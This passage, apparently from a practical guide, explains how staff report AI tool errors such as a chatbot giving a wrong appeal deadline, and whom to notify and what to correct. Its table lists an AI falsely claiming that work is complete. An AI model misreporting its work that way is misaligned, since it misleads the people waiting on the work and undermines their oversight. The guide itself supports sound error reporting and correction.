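If the adviser has only a minute, one sentence can cover the essentials: "On 4 November the chatbot told a student they had 15 working days to appeal against an exam mark, but section 8 allows 10."

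The prompt and output should be exact copies, because a paraphrase can remove the words that caused the failure. The adviser should include any earlier messages in the conversation, since an opinion or instruction there may have affected the answer. She should also note the product version if the tool displays one, and remove names and case details before anything goes to the supplier.

A report of bias needs both versions of the case and the number of times each result appeared. A report of overconfidence needs the number of right and wrong answers. For an omission, the reporter should quote the passage the output left out. The social work manager could send the supplier the results for all 20 pairs, with one pair of summaries as an illustration.

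### Who to tell, and what to correct

The registrar should first contact the 15 students, because some of them may still have time to appeal. He should then ask the appeals office to accept late appeals from those who relied on the chatbot. Whoever runs the chatbot can block questions about appeals, or send them to a member of staff, until the supplier fixes the fault. The registrar should add the student's question to the test set he reruns after the repair.

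The right people and corrections depend on where the error ended up.

| Failure | Who to tell | What to correct |
|---|---|---|
| False reference in a published report | The writer, the client and anyone known to have cited the report | The report, with a dated note, and any conclusion that relied on the reference |
| Invented statement in a case file | The person described and everyone who has used the file | The file, any copies sent elsewhere, and any decision based on it |
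| Bias in letters or summaries | The head of the service, the equality officer and the supplier | Earlier cases as well as the tool |
| False claim that work is complete | Whoever is waiting for the work | The unfinished part, and anything already built on it |

Copies are easy to forget. If a council corrects its own file but not the summary it sent to a hospital, the hospital will go on using the false statement. Data protection law in the UK and the EU gives people a right to have inaccurate personal data about them corrected, but they can use that right only if they find out about the error.

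After a few months, the registrar can use the reports to decide what to teach staff. The reports will give him a rough idea of each pattern's coverage but not its error ratio, because nobody reports a right answer. Twenty reports about deadlines might mean that the chatbot is bad at deadlines, or just that students ask about them most often. He will have to estimate the error ratio from his monthly random sample of conversations.
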